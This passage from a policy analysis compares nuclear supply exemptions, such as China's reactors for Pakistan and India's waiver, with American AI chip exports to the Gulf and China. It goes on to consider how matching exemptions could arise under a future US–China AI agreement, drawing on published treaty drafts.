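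China protested strongly. It got the IAEA's board to discuss the plan in November 2021 and called for a special committee, open to all the agency's members, to consider it. It argued that the three partners should not go ahead until governments had agreed on how safeguards would apply. In 2022 it submitted a critical paper to the NPT review conference. It then proposed a resolution at the IAEA's general conference but withdrew it for lack of support.

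There is no public evidence that China has responded to AUKUS by promising a naval reactor to a partner. It is supplying Pakistan with eight submarines, but they are conventionally powered, and the two countries agreed on them in 2015, six years before AUKUS.

One reason may be that, whatever the rules allowed, China would have to share some of its most closely guarded military technology to match the deal, and few of its partners could operate a nuclear submarine. In the model, *b* would be below even *d*₂. So far China has protested AUKUS without matching it, but this is weak evidence of how it would act if it had a willing partner and a product it wanted to sell. Australia has also not yet received its first submarine, and China could still respond.

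### The nuclear cases compared

The last column of the table gives the response of the patron's or partner's main rivals.

| Patron and partner | Ground | Consent sought | Conditions | Reactors built by 2026 | Rival's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and India: Kudankulam-1 and -2 | Grandfather clause, citing the 1988 agreement | No | Safeguards | 2 | The United States accused Russia of violating the guidelines |
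| Russia and India: fuel for Tarapur, 2001 and 2006 | Safety exception | No, though Russia notified the group in 2006 | Safeguards | None (fuel only) | The United States asked Russia to cancel in 2001 and had reservations in 2006; Pakistan objected in 2001 |
| United States and India: 2008 | Waiver, open to all suppliers | Yes | Separation of civilian plants, safeguards, an additional protocol and a pledge to continue the test moratorium | No American or French reactors; Russia has begun four more at Kudankulam | China joined the consensus, then agreed to supply Chashma-3 and -4 |
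| China and Pakistan: Chashma-1 | China was outside the group | Not needed | Safeguards | 1 | The United States later pressed China to join a suppliers' body |
| China and Pakistan: Chashma-2 | Grandfather clause, with a contract from May 2004 | Not needed | Safeguards | 1 | The United States accepted that the clause applied |
| China and Pakistan: Chashma-3 and -4 | Grandfather clause, citing a 2003 agreement | No | Safeguards | 2 | The United States objected; India expressed concern |
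| China and Pakistan: Karachi-2 and -3 | Grandfather clause, citing an older cooperation agreement | No | Safeguards | 2 | The United States and India objected |
| China and Pakistan: Chashma-5 | No specific agreement cited prominently in public | No | Safeguards | None (1 under construction) | Little public protest |
| United States, United Kingdom and Australia: AUKUS | Provision for military propulsion in Australia's safeguards agreement | No waiver needed; arrangements to be agreed with the IAEA | Special safeguards arrangements; no nuclear weapons | None | China protested, with no known matching transfer |

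## American AI chip exports to Gulf partners and China's response

China had accepted the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines before it agreed to build Chashma-3, so the other members could accuse it of breaking a promise. China has made no comparable promise about AI chips. The United States alone decides which countries may buy the most advanced American chips, and since 2025 it has allowed sales to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The Chinese company Huawei is offering its own AI chips to other governments. This appears to resemble the India and Pakistan case, since one power is favouring its partners and a rival is supplying others.

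### How the controls work

Companies train and run large AI models on specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia leads the market for them. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which exports need a licence. It sorts countries into groups and requires licences for the ones it trusts least. Companies headquartered in China need a licence wherever they want the chips delivered. BIS also claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, so it can restrict sales by foreign manufacturers.

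Washington imposed its first sweeping limits on chips for China in October 2022 and extended the restrictions to Middle Eastern countries a year later, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. Officials feared that chips sold to the Gulf would end up in China, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). The Gulf states lost access mainly because of what China might do with their chips, whereas the nuclear rule excluded Pakistan because of its own uninspected plants.

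### From three tiers to separate deals

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips and the weights (learned numbers) of the most advanced AI models. The main compliance date was 15 May, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. The rule divided the world into three tiers. According to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, its stated purpose was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted certain security measures.

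This was somewhat like the general criteria that Berman suggested for nuclear trade in 2005, since buyers could look up the conditions and decide whether to meet them. But Washington had written the conditions by itself and could drop them without other countries' agreement. It dropped them 48 hours before companies had to comply, calling the requirements "burdensome", according to Kharon, a company that analyses trade risks. Industry and several American partners and allies had protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

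Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed possible replacements for the rule, including new controls on smuggling hotspots and direct negotiations with individual governments. The administration has since used both. It reached a technology agreement with the UAE that same month, while Nvidia announced a large sale to Saudi Arabia during Donald Trump's visit to Riyadh.

BIS did not formally rescind the Biden rule until November 2026. Until then, its regulations required a licence for the most advanced chips worldwide, but BIS enforced that requirement only for its less trusted country groups and for companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Agency guidance therefore exempted most of the world.

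### Licence-free chips for the UAE

In 2025 Washington let the UAE and Saudi Arabia buy up to 35,000 chips each. In July 2026 it went much further for the UAE with a new rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which lets UAE government agencies buy advanced chips without a licence and sets no limit on the number. The rule gives the same treatment to the state-backed AI company G42, its cloud division Core42, and eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. Other buyers in the country still need a licence.

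BIS also moved the UAE into a country group that includes the closest American partners. It cited the UAE's help against Iran, its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States and its work on its own export controls. Freifeld's Reuters report on the rule, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026), also pointed to Iran and to new revenue for American companies. BIS did not cite competition with Chinese suppliers as a reason.

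The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply again. Export control specialists quoted in EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) had never seen such a clause and could not tell whether G42 would only have to incorporate in an American state or sell a majority stake. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the approval without restructuring the companies.

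India gave inspectors access to more plants in return for its waiver, but it kept control of its nuclear companies. The G42 clause requires something closer to control of the buyer. It also gives Washington a date on which the buyer's access to chips ends unless someone acts to extend it. The suppliers set no such date in India's waiver.

### Chips announced and chips delivered

Nvidia's 2025 partnership with Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, planned for hundreds of thousands of chips over five years, starting with 18,000. In October 2026 the two companies announced about 27,000 more, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). About 6,000 of these were due to start entering service by the end of the year. The other 21,000 should follow from mid-2027, but the companies have yet to sign final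 agreements for them. More than half of the planned capacity is for an unnamed American customer.

The 18,000 and 27,000 chips total 45,000, which is 10,000 more than Washington approved for Saudi Arabia in 2025. Humain will probably need further permission, unless the American customer's chips count separately.

The United States approved the export of 300,000 AI chips to Qatar on 23 November 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) calls the deal a Super Intelligence Partnership, using the administration's new name for advanced AI. Up to 200,000 of the chips are for data centres in Qatar that American companies own, and the rest are for QAI, a state-owned company.

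| Partner | American permission | Announced plans |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Up to 35,000 chips in 2025; no licence for approved buyers since July 2026 | Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster, as the first part of a five-gigawatt campus |
| Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 chips in 2025 | 18,000 chips, then about 27,000 more, within a five-year plan for hundreds of thousands |
| Qatar | 300,000 chips in November 2026 | Up to 200,000 for American-owned data centres and the rest for QAI |

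When they announced these permissions and plans, neither the governments nor the companies said how many chips had been delivered. Deliveries could fall far short of what was approved or planned. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that American licensing records for China, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November, listed large approved orders as "not shipped". India's nuclear waiver has similarly yet to produce an American or French reactor.

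### What China can offer

The best-documented Chinese offer is in Malaysia. In September 2026 the Malaysian government was seriously considering Huawei chips for a $494 million project meant to give it more control over national data, according to *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. If it chose them, it would be the first foreign government known to have officially chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones. The number of chips it would buy was unclear. Huawei was also competing to build an AI data centre for the Egyptian government.

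Huawei's chips are still far behind Nvidia's, and it cannot easily spare its best ones. Malaysia was considering the Ascend 910C because the more advanced Ascend 950 was still in limited production. Demand in China is also heavy. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 of Huawei's most powerful chips in one data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by the Russian news agency Prime. That is several times as many chips as Washington approved for Saudi Arabia in 2025. Huawei would presumably find it hard to supply DeepSeek and also fill an order on the scale of the Qatari deal.

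Chinese AI models, unlike chips, do not have to be manufactured for each buyer. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can download them. Users still need chips to run the models, and in the Gulf those chips are mostly American. Publishing weights also does little to favour a partner such as Malaysia, since its rivals can download the same files.

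In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which he presented as a way to share the benefits of AI more widely. This may appeal to governments that dislike depending on American licences. But membership would not replace a data centre, and the proposal did not promise chips to any named country.

### One state's rule

China never agreed to American chip controls, so none of these offers is a counter-exemption. When Huawei bids for a contract in Egypt, it is competing for a customer. Unlike the reactor sales at Chashma, such a bid needs no waiver or earlier agreement.

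BIS claims that its rules cover some Chinese chips. When it abandoned the Biden rule in May 2025, it warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips risked violating American export controls, with penalties that could include prison, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to rescind rule on export controls for AI chips*. American officials warned other countries about the Ascend 910C, the chip Malaysia was considering. Washington could therefore see a Huawei sale to Malaysia as disregarding its rules. But China would be defying a foreign law rather than breaking its own commitment, so other governments would have much less reason to hold the sale against it.

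The United States can grant exemptions for chip exports without persuading other governments, which it had to do for India's nuclear waiver. Allied governments have no vote, so they cannot demand conditions the way Austria and New Zealand did in Vienna. The UAE rule took effect on the day it reached public inspection, and BIS did not have to invite public comment first. If another company in the UAE wants licence-free chips, the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

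A unilateral exemption is easier to revoke than a multilateral one. BIS could end G42's access by itself, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group would need a consensus to end India's exemption.

The two systems also verify compliance differently. The IAEA, to which both China and the United States belong, inspects Chashma. In the UAE, BIS posts an export control officer who works with the local authorities, and chip companies check their own customers. China has no reason to accept the results of these American-run checks as neutral, but none of its own promises depend on them.

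### Did the Gulf deals lead China to supply others?

Even without a shared rule, one power's favours to its partners might lead a rival to supply other countries. In this case, the United States gives the UAE and Saudi Arabia access to advanced computing power, and China would then supply other countries so as not to fall behind. The timing is consistent with this, since Huawei's bids in Malaysia and Egypt became public in September 2026, 16 months after the first Gulf agreements and two months after the UAE gained its licence-free access.

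The stated motives do not involve the Gulf. Bloomberg attributed Huawei's search for customers abroad to the company's improving manufacturing, and a person familiar with the Malaysian government's thinking said that it regarded the choice as purely commercial. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has said that the country does not want to be only a consumer of foreign technology. These explanations could be incomplete, since governments often describe strategic purchases as commercial.

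China's choice of customers does not fit the Pakistan case well either. China supplied Pakistan partly because Pakistan was India's rival, but neither Malaysia nor Egypt is a similar rival of the UAE or Saudi Arabia. A better parallel would be a Chinese offer of AI chips to Iran, which is at war with the United States.

There is also some evidence that Chinese exports influence American policy. BIS issued its warning about Huawei chips on 13 May 2025, before the Gulf agreements had delivered anything, so Washington was already worried about Chinese exports. When Huawei bid in Egypt, Trump's officials began preparing a counterbid, which is a clear case of the United States matching a rival. It resembles the Soviet and American competition over nuclear assistance in the 1950s more than China's sales to Pakistan.

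America's partner countries may also be matching one another. The UAE got its exemption in July 2026, and Qatar got approval for 300,000 chips in November. A week later, Nvidia said that its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030. This sequence fits Ted Poe's 2005 warning that one exemption would bring more requests, but timing alone is weak evidence, since Qatar and Israel both had their own reasons to want the chips.

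Finally, the United States also allows the sale of some advanced chips to China. In January 2026 BIS loosened its policy in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), and it now considers licences for some of these chips case by case. The House committee's records show that BIS approved 879,868 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested. That is more than twice the combined total of 370,000 for the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, counting only approvals that state a quantity. The chips for China are older models, and few if any may have arrived. Still, the United States was offering to sell chips to China, the rival whose reaction is in question, and it made no comparable offer in the case of India's waiver and Pakistan.

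The opposite view therefore has little support so far. It is also becoming harder to test, because since November Malaysia has needed American licences that it did not need before. If Malaysia now buys from Huawei, the new licence requirement will explain its choice at least as well as anything Washington did for the Gulf.

### Would refusing partners hand them to China?

American officials defend the exports by saying the United States should keep China from dominating AI data centres the way it came to dominate telecommunications. The Commerce Department said in November 2026 that it was committed to promoting "the global adoption of American technology", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. On this view, partners with money and cheap energy will build data centres anyway, and if Washington refuses to sell them chips, they will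 buy from Huawei. Huawei would then gain revenue and experience, and American officials would have less say over how the partners use the chips.

The assumption that Huawei could replace American suppliers is weak for the Gulf today. No other company's chips match Nvidia's newest generation for training models, and the American alternatives, from AMD and Qualcomm, need the same approvals, so Gulf companies that want to train the most advanced models could not simply switch. Given DeepSeek's order, Huawei would also struggle to supply hundreds of thousands of chips to several Gulf states at once. An American refusal in 2025 would probably have left the Gulf with smaller and slower projects, at least for some years, rather than equivalent projects using Chinese chips.

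The argument is stronger for modest projects, where a government may accept a slower chip for more independence. But access alone did not secure Malaysia's loyalty, since it was leaning towards Huawei while it could still buy American chips without a licence. As Huawei's production grows, more buyers will be able to use the company as a bargaining tool, as India used Moscow in the 1950s.

Condoleezza Rice made a similar case for the India deal. But France and Russia also belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so India could not buy many foreign reactors from anyone while the group's rule held. The United States has no agreement that binds China on AI chips, so if it refuses to sell them, it leaves the Gulf market to China as soon as Huawei can supply it.

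### Diversion, rented chips and leverage

Critics worry first that exported chips will reach China. In one American indictment, prosecutors allege that smugglers used hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real Nvidia servers to dummy machines before shipping the real servers to China, according to Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026). In November 2026 the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries over alleged diversion. Although these cases come from Southeast Asia rather than the Gulf, they show that the buyer's location on an export form is a poor guide to where the chips end up. Chips are also much easier to move than reactors.

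A Chinese company can also use chips without moving them, by renting computing time in someone else's data centre. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had long advised that its rules did not cover this, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Chinese companies rented capacity in Malaysia and elsewhere. Pakistan had no comparable way to use a reactor in India.

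BIS restricted such rentals in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence for chips bound for any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Chinese company Moonshot AI has since cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

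The same rule added licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil but kept the exception for approved buyers in the UAE, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). G42 can therefore still import chips without a licence. It probably cannot freely rent them to Chinese companies, because BIS said in July that its approval did not override restrictions on how buyers use the chips, and those restrictions now include the limit on rentals. BIS also threatened import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system for countries that tolerate evasion.

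These rules address part of the criticism, if BIS enforces them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the security risks before it approved the chips for China. The department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule, and the treasury secretary had accused the commerce secretary of resisting tougher controls. The department may not strictly enforce a rule it did not want. But most of Qatar's chips will be in American-owned data centres, whose operators are directly subject to American law.

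The third worry is that Washington loses some leverage after a sale. It can refuse to sell chips until the buyer accepts its conditions, but once they are running, it can only threaten to withhold the next ones. That threat still matters because AI companies need new chips every few years, and the Gulf's software and cloud services are largely American too. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute nevertheless argues that the Gulf will gain autonomy over time by building its AI industry into America's. Core42 is expanding a data centre in New York state, and MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has backed OpenAI and Anthropic, so cutting off the UAE would hurt American companies as well.

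The UAE also has leverage over the United States. It has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion there, and it hosts American forces at bases that the war with Iran has made more important. Joshi thinks Washington softened its objections to Chashma-3 partly because it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Washington could find it just as awkward to cut off G42 when the company's approval expires on 6 April 2027.

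## How matching exemptions could arise under an agreement on AI

The United States can cut off G42's chip supply because it sets its chip controls alone. If it agreed with China on a limit that bound them both, each could exempt its partners from the limit and accuse the other of breaking it. The nuclear suppliers were in that position before 2008. No such agreement on AI exists, so any study of how one might fail has to rely on published drafts and the nuclear cases.

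### What the two governments have agreed so far

According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to start a dialogue on "super intelligence", which the White House said would meet by November. They also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. In November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

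The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's state news agency gave a vaguer account, relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in which Xi said only that the two countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control.

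None of this limits how large a model a company may train or how many chips a country may sell. In a speech in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to the Brazilian magazine Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that large disputes over AI chips and export controls remained after the meeting. At the start of December 2026, the United States and China appeared to have no binding shared limit on developing AI or supplying it to others, and either could leave the dialogue without breaking a rule.

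### Two proposals for limits

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, would restrain AI development mostly without a treaty. They worry that a state that alone had superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate the others, and that a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to building it, first by spying and tampering with the model's training and, in the worst case, by firing missiles at data centres. If every government knows this, none should try to build it first. They call a treaty to pause development "toothless" without verification, because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

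Hendrycks and his co-authors want rules for chips, and name the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a precedent. Sellers would apply for a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Buyers with a good record could earn an exemption if they reported every resale or move. Officials would verify that buyers had scrapped the chips they declared obsolete. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that if the United States guards its chips like bomb material, China may do the same.

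An exemption that any well-behaved buyer can earn resembles general criteria more than it does India's waiver. But the aim is to keep chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, and governments disagree about which states are pariahs. The United States is at war with Iran, while China might regard Iran as a customer. If each power kept its own list, either could supply a country on the other's list and say it had broken no rule.

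Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a possible treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, and they accept that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty. Their draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly fewer than were used to train models near the frontier in 2025. It also requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared facility that inspectors can visit.

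The draft makes exceptions for activities rather than countries. A technical body may authorise larger training runs for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and other work that its director considers safe. Countries in the agreement may keep the chips they already have, but they must list and consolidate their clusters within 120 days. People may also keep using models trained before the agreement, but may use no more than 10²³ operations to train them further. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's grandfather clause never set a comparable limit for reactors.

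The agreement has no special category for allies. The technical body would normally approve chip sales between member countries and refuse sales to countries outside the agreement. An American partner that joined and accepted inspectors could therefore buy many chips without an exemption, but a country that stayed out, as India had stayed out of the NPT in 2005, could buy almost none. Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips, needs separate treatment because China claims it. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement used for Taiwan's nuclear program. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

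At first the United States and China would be the only members of the council that governs the agreement, and each could veto any exemption. China could also have vetoed India's waiver in 2008, but it would have stood alone against 44 other governments. It would not face that isolation in a council of two. If the United States sought an exemption for a partner, China could demand something in return for its consent, most obviously an exemption for a partner of its own. One-sided exemptions would therefore become less likely and matching pairs more likely. Each pair would loosen the limit twice, although both exemptions would be open and negotiated, unlike China's claim about Chashma-3.

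### A hypothetical sequence

In this hypothetical scenario, the United States, China and the other chip-producing countries agree a few years from now to cap the AI computing power they supply to any third country. Some companies have already contracted to supply more than the cap allows, and no government wants to pay for cancelling those deals, so the agreement exempts existing contracts.

Governments would soon disagree about what an existing contract is. Nvidia and Humain, for example, have not signed final agreements for all the chips in their five-year plan. If the plan counts as a contract, the exemption could cover chips that nobody has ordered yet. A closed list would prevent this. Each supplier would name the buyer, the amount of computing power and the last delivery date for every exempted contract, and the cap would apply to everything else. Lantos wanted a list like this from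 China in 2004, when he warned about follow-on contracts.

A cut-off date is also necessary, but it can encourage suppliers to rush to sign contracts before it, as China may have done with Chashma-2. Negotiators could choose a date earlier than the day their talks became public, though companies that had signed contracts in good faith after the cut-off would object.

The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips shows how narrow an exemption for existing business can be. According to WilmerHale, shipments already on their way could continue under the old rules only if they arrived within 30 days. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a 90-day transition period for existing arrangements. BIS could set such short deadlines because it did not need the companies' consent, but a country with large unfinished orders might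 refuse to sign a treaty that included them.

Suppose an American partner wants more chips than the cap allows. It hosts American bases and has promised to invest in the United States, so Washington asks the other members for a waiver and lobbies until they agree. Members could avoid granting a special favour by writing general criteria before any country applied. They could, for example, offer a higher cap to any country that opened all its data centres to inspectors and reported every transfer. China's partner would then know what it had to do to qualify.

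The nuclear case suggests that the two patrons would resist criteria that excluded their own partners or admitted their rival's. They might be more flexible at the start, when both want an agreement, than after one of them has a particular country to defend. Exempting activities rather than countries, as MIRI's draft does, would reduce the problem but not remove it, because a government could describe a general-purpose model as a medical project. Inspectors would have to check what the model was learning to do.

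China then decides to supply its own partner with chips above the cap. Because the United States would refuse a waiver, China instead claims that a technology agreement signed before the cut-off date covers the chips, but it will not publish the text. Other members could quickly reject this claim if the AI agreement included a closed list of exempt earlier contracts. If it didn't, they could at least require any supplier relying on an old contract to show it to inspectors, with the prices blacked out.

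Such a claim would be even harder to make under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. It requires 14 days' notice of every planned transfer of AI chips, and the technical body must approve each transfer. China could still ship the chips without approval, but it would have to violate the agreement openly instead of citing an unpublished contract.

China may have wanted to sell even without the waiver for the American partner. If the waiver only made the sale easier, as India's waiver probably did for China's reactor sales to Pakistan, refusing waivers while leaving old contracts vaguely defined would only delay the second exemption. Governments drafting an agreement may therefore gain more from allowing no additions to the list of old contracts than from making waivers hard to get.

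Finally, the United States objects but takes no action, because it also wants a trade deal and China's help in ending a war. There was a small sign of this kind of trade-off before the Shenzhen meeting. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that when reporters asked Trump about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, he said he did not think "you want to insult China just before you get there". Neither his opening remarks to Xi nor China's account of the meeting mentioned AI chips. But his administration had announced the new rule on remote access that week, so it had not given up on chip controls to keep the summit friendly.

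An automatic penalty would make enforcement depend less on other events at the time. A country that exceeded the cap on computing power might have the excess deducted from its allowance unless the other members voted to forgive it. The country could not block the penalty on its own, as an accused member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group can.

The MIRI draft does not solve that problem for its two most powerful members. Its penalties include extra monitoring, sanctions and giving up AI hardware, but the council must first find a violation. Council decisions require consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. Both might also refuse to join an agreement with automatic penalties, especially if they did not trust the inspectors to establish the facts.

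A government could carry out the sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe without anyone else's vote, but it might not attack a data centre over a few thousand chips too many. The threat is more credible against a project that might soon produce superintelligence. The threat would do little to stop exemptions that grew slowly, since no single shipment would seem worth the risk of retaliation.

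### How an exemption can grow without a new exemption

Even a closed list can fail if it limits the number of chips but not their computing power. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agreement lets a partner keep 100,000 chips and replace them as they age, and that each new chip is 2.5 times as fast as the one it replaces. After the partner has replaced all its chips *n* times, it has as much computing power as 100,000 × 2.5ⁿ of the original chips.

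| | Number of chips | Speed of each chip | Total computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| After one replacement | 100,000 | 2.5 | 250,000 |
| After two replacements | 100,000 | 6.25 | 625,000 |

The partner now has 6.25 times as much computing power, although it has received no further exemption and has never owned more than the permitted number of chips. If it replaces them every four years, this takes eight years, about as long as China took to bring Chashma-3 from agreement to operation. If the partner secretly keeps the old chips running, its total is 975,000, nearly ten times what it began with.

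Replacement clauses mattered much less for reactors than they would for AI chips. China's promise of lifetime support and fuel for Chashma-1 and Chashma-2 keeps two small reactors running without adding much capacity. A similar promise to maintain and replace chips could allow a large expansion in computing capacity, because the new chips could be much more powerful than the old ones.

The obvious remedy is to cap total computing power rather than the number of chips. If the cap equalled the computing power of 100,000 original chips, the partner could own only 40,000 of the next generation, or 16,000 of the one after that. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the American rule on remote access already sets its threshold in total processing performance, a measure of how much calculation a data centre's chips can do.

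As further safeguards, the MIRI draft counts retired chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, and it restricts research into faster chips. The council may limit annual chip production but should leave enough to replace ageing chips. If the ban on faster designs held, the partner in the example could still upgrade once, from its old chips to the best ones that existed when the agreement began, but it would have no faster generation to buy after that.

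Limits defined by the newest chip loosen over time without any change to the rules. In a television interview in November 2026, Trump suggested that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced. A treaty that allowed exports of everything except the latest generation would likewise free each generation for export once the next one came out.

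A partner's abilities can also grow under a cap on computing power, because developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a fixed stock of chips could train a model that would have needed 27 times as many operations at the start. The estimate is an average of past progress, and the trend may not continue. The draft restricts research as well as chips partly because of these efficiency gains, and the research restrictions will make it much less popular with scientists and companies.

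### Where the comparison with reactors fails

A power reactor takes years to build and is visible in satellite images. The members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had eight years to object before Chashma-3 produced any electricity. A data centre takes less time to build, and a finished one can receive new chips within weeks. Other governments would have less time to organise a response, which would make it easier for a supplier to get away with an exemption.

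Large data centres are hard to hide, though. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find one with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to be difficult below 100. A large counter-exemption would therefore be as public as the reactors at Karachi, while a small one could stay hidden and might never need a legal excuse. Secrecy could also lead to matching by mistake. If China wrongly suspected that Washington was secretly supplying a partner, it might secretly supply a partner of its own.

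Pakistan's reactors depend on Chinese fuel, so China can stop them if Pakistan misuses them. Chips run on ordinary electricity, so a supplier's main leverage after delivery is that the partner needs new ones every few years. If an agreement banned replacements, an exemption would gradually lose its value even if no one revoked it. Hendrycks and his co-authors also suggest chips that stop working unless the supplier regularly renews their authorisation. That would give the supplier something like China's control over fuel. It might also make patrons more willing to grant exemptions, because they could withdraw them later, though a partner might not want data centres that a foreign government can switch off.

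A patron can also rent out computing power without exporting any chips. If China kept its chips at home and let a partner use them over the internet, it could match an American exemption while the partner's official stock stayed at zero. The MIRI draft lets countries outside the agreement rent chips this way if inspectors monitor their use, and according to its commentary, members could ban the practice if necessary. Renting would be worth less to the partner than owning the chips, since China could end the service at any time. The partner could then complain, as Pakistan did about India, that its rival had better terms.

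The American rules show how a treaty might deal with rentals. Under the November rule, chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their use changes, according to National Law Review. Holland & Knight says the rule also covers a data centre whose non-Chinese customer is training a model for a Chinese company. A treaty could similarly end an exemption if the exempted chips began to do restricted work or serve someone else. Inspectors would need to know who was using the chips and for what, which would be far more intrusive than counting fuel rods at Chashma.

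Models are even harder to control than chips. China could in theory stop fuelling a reactor, but it cannot recall model weights it has copied to a partner. Hendrycks and his co-authors call publicly released weights "irreversibly proliferated". A mistaken exemption for a model would therefore be permanent. Governments would also have to build much of the control from scratch, because the November rule removed the American export control on advanced models' weights, according to Holland & Knight.

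Private companies complicate the count further. A state company built Pakistan's reactors and the Pakistani government owns them, so it was clear which country they belonged to. Most of Qatar's approved chips, by contrast, are for American-owned data centres. If a treaty counted those chips as American, Qatar could host far more computing power than its cap allowed without any waiver. China could give a partner country the same advantage by building Chinese-owned data centres there, and neither power would have to admit to an exemption. Counting chips by location would prevent this, but American cloud companies would probably lobby against it.

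Few companies can yet supply the best chips. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors for them, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential to their production. China's industry is growing, but Huawei's best chips remain scarce. For now, matching a large American exemption would be much harder for China than building two small reactors was, even if an agreement allowed it. It will become easier as Chinese chip production grows.

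The biggest difference may be that a patron would lose more by sharing AI than by sharing reactors. China did not become weaker when Pakistan acquired a power reactor under inspection. But a government that gave a partner its most capable AI system would give away part of its own lead, and its rival might steal a copy from the partner. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that even American companies would need years to protect their models from the most capable foreign intelligence services. A partner with weaker security would be an easier target. China may have failed to match AUKUS for a similar reason.

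Fear of the technology would add to this reluctance. If leaders believed that a partner's AI could escape human control, they would oppose that partner exceeding the limit just as they would oppose their rival doing so. The two powers would then have a reason to cooperate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did against the spread of nuclear weapons. Not all leaders believe this today. In Shenzhen, Trump described AI as almost entirely positive, with some negative aspects that needed care.

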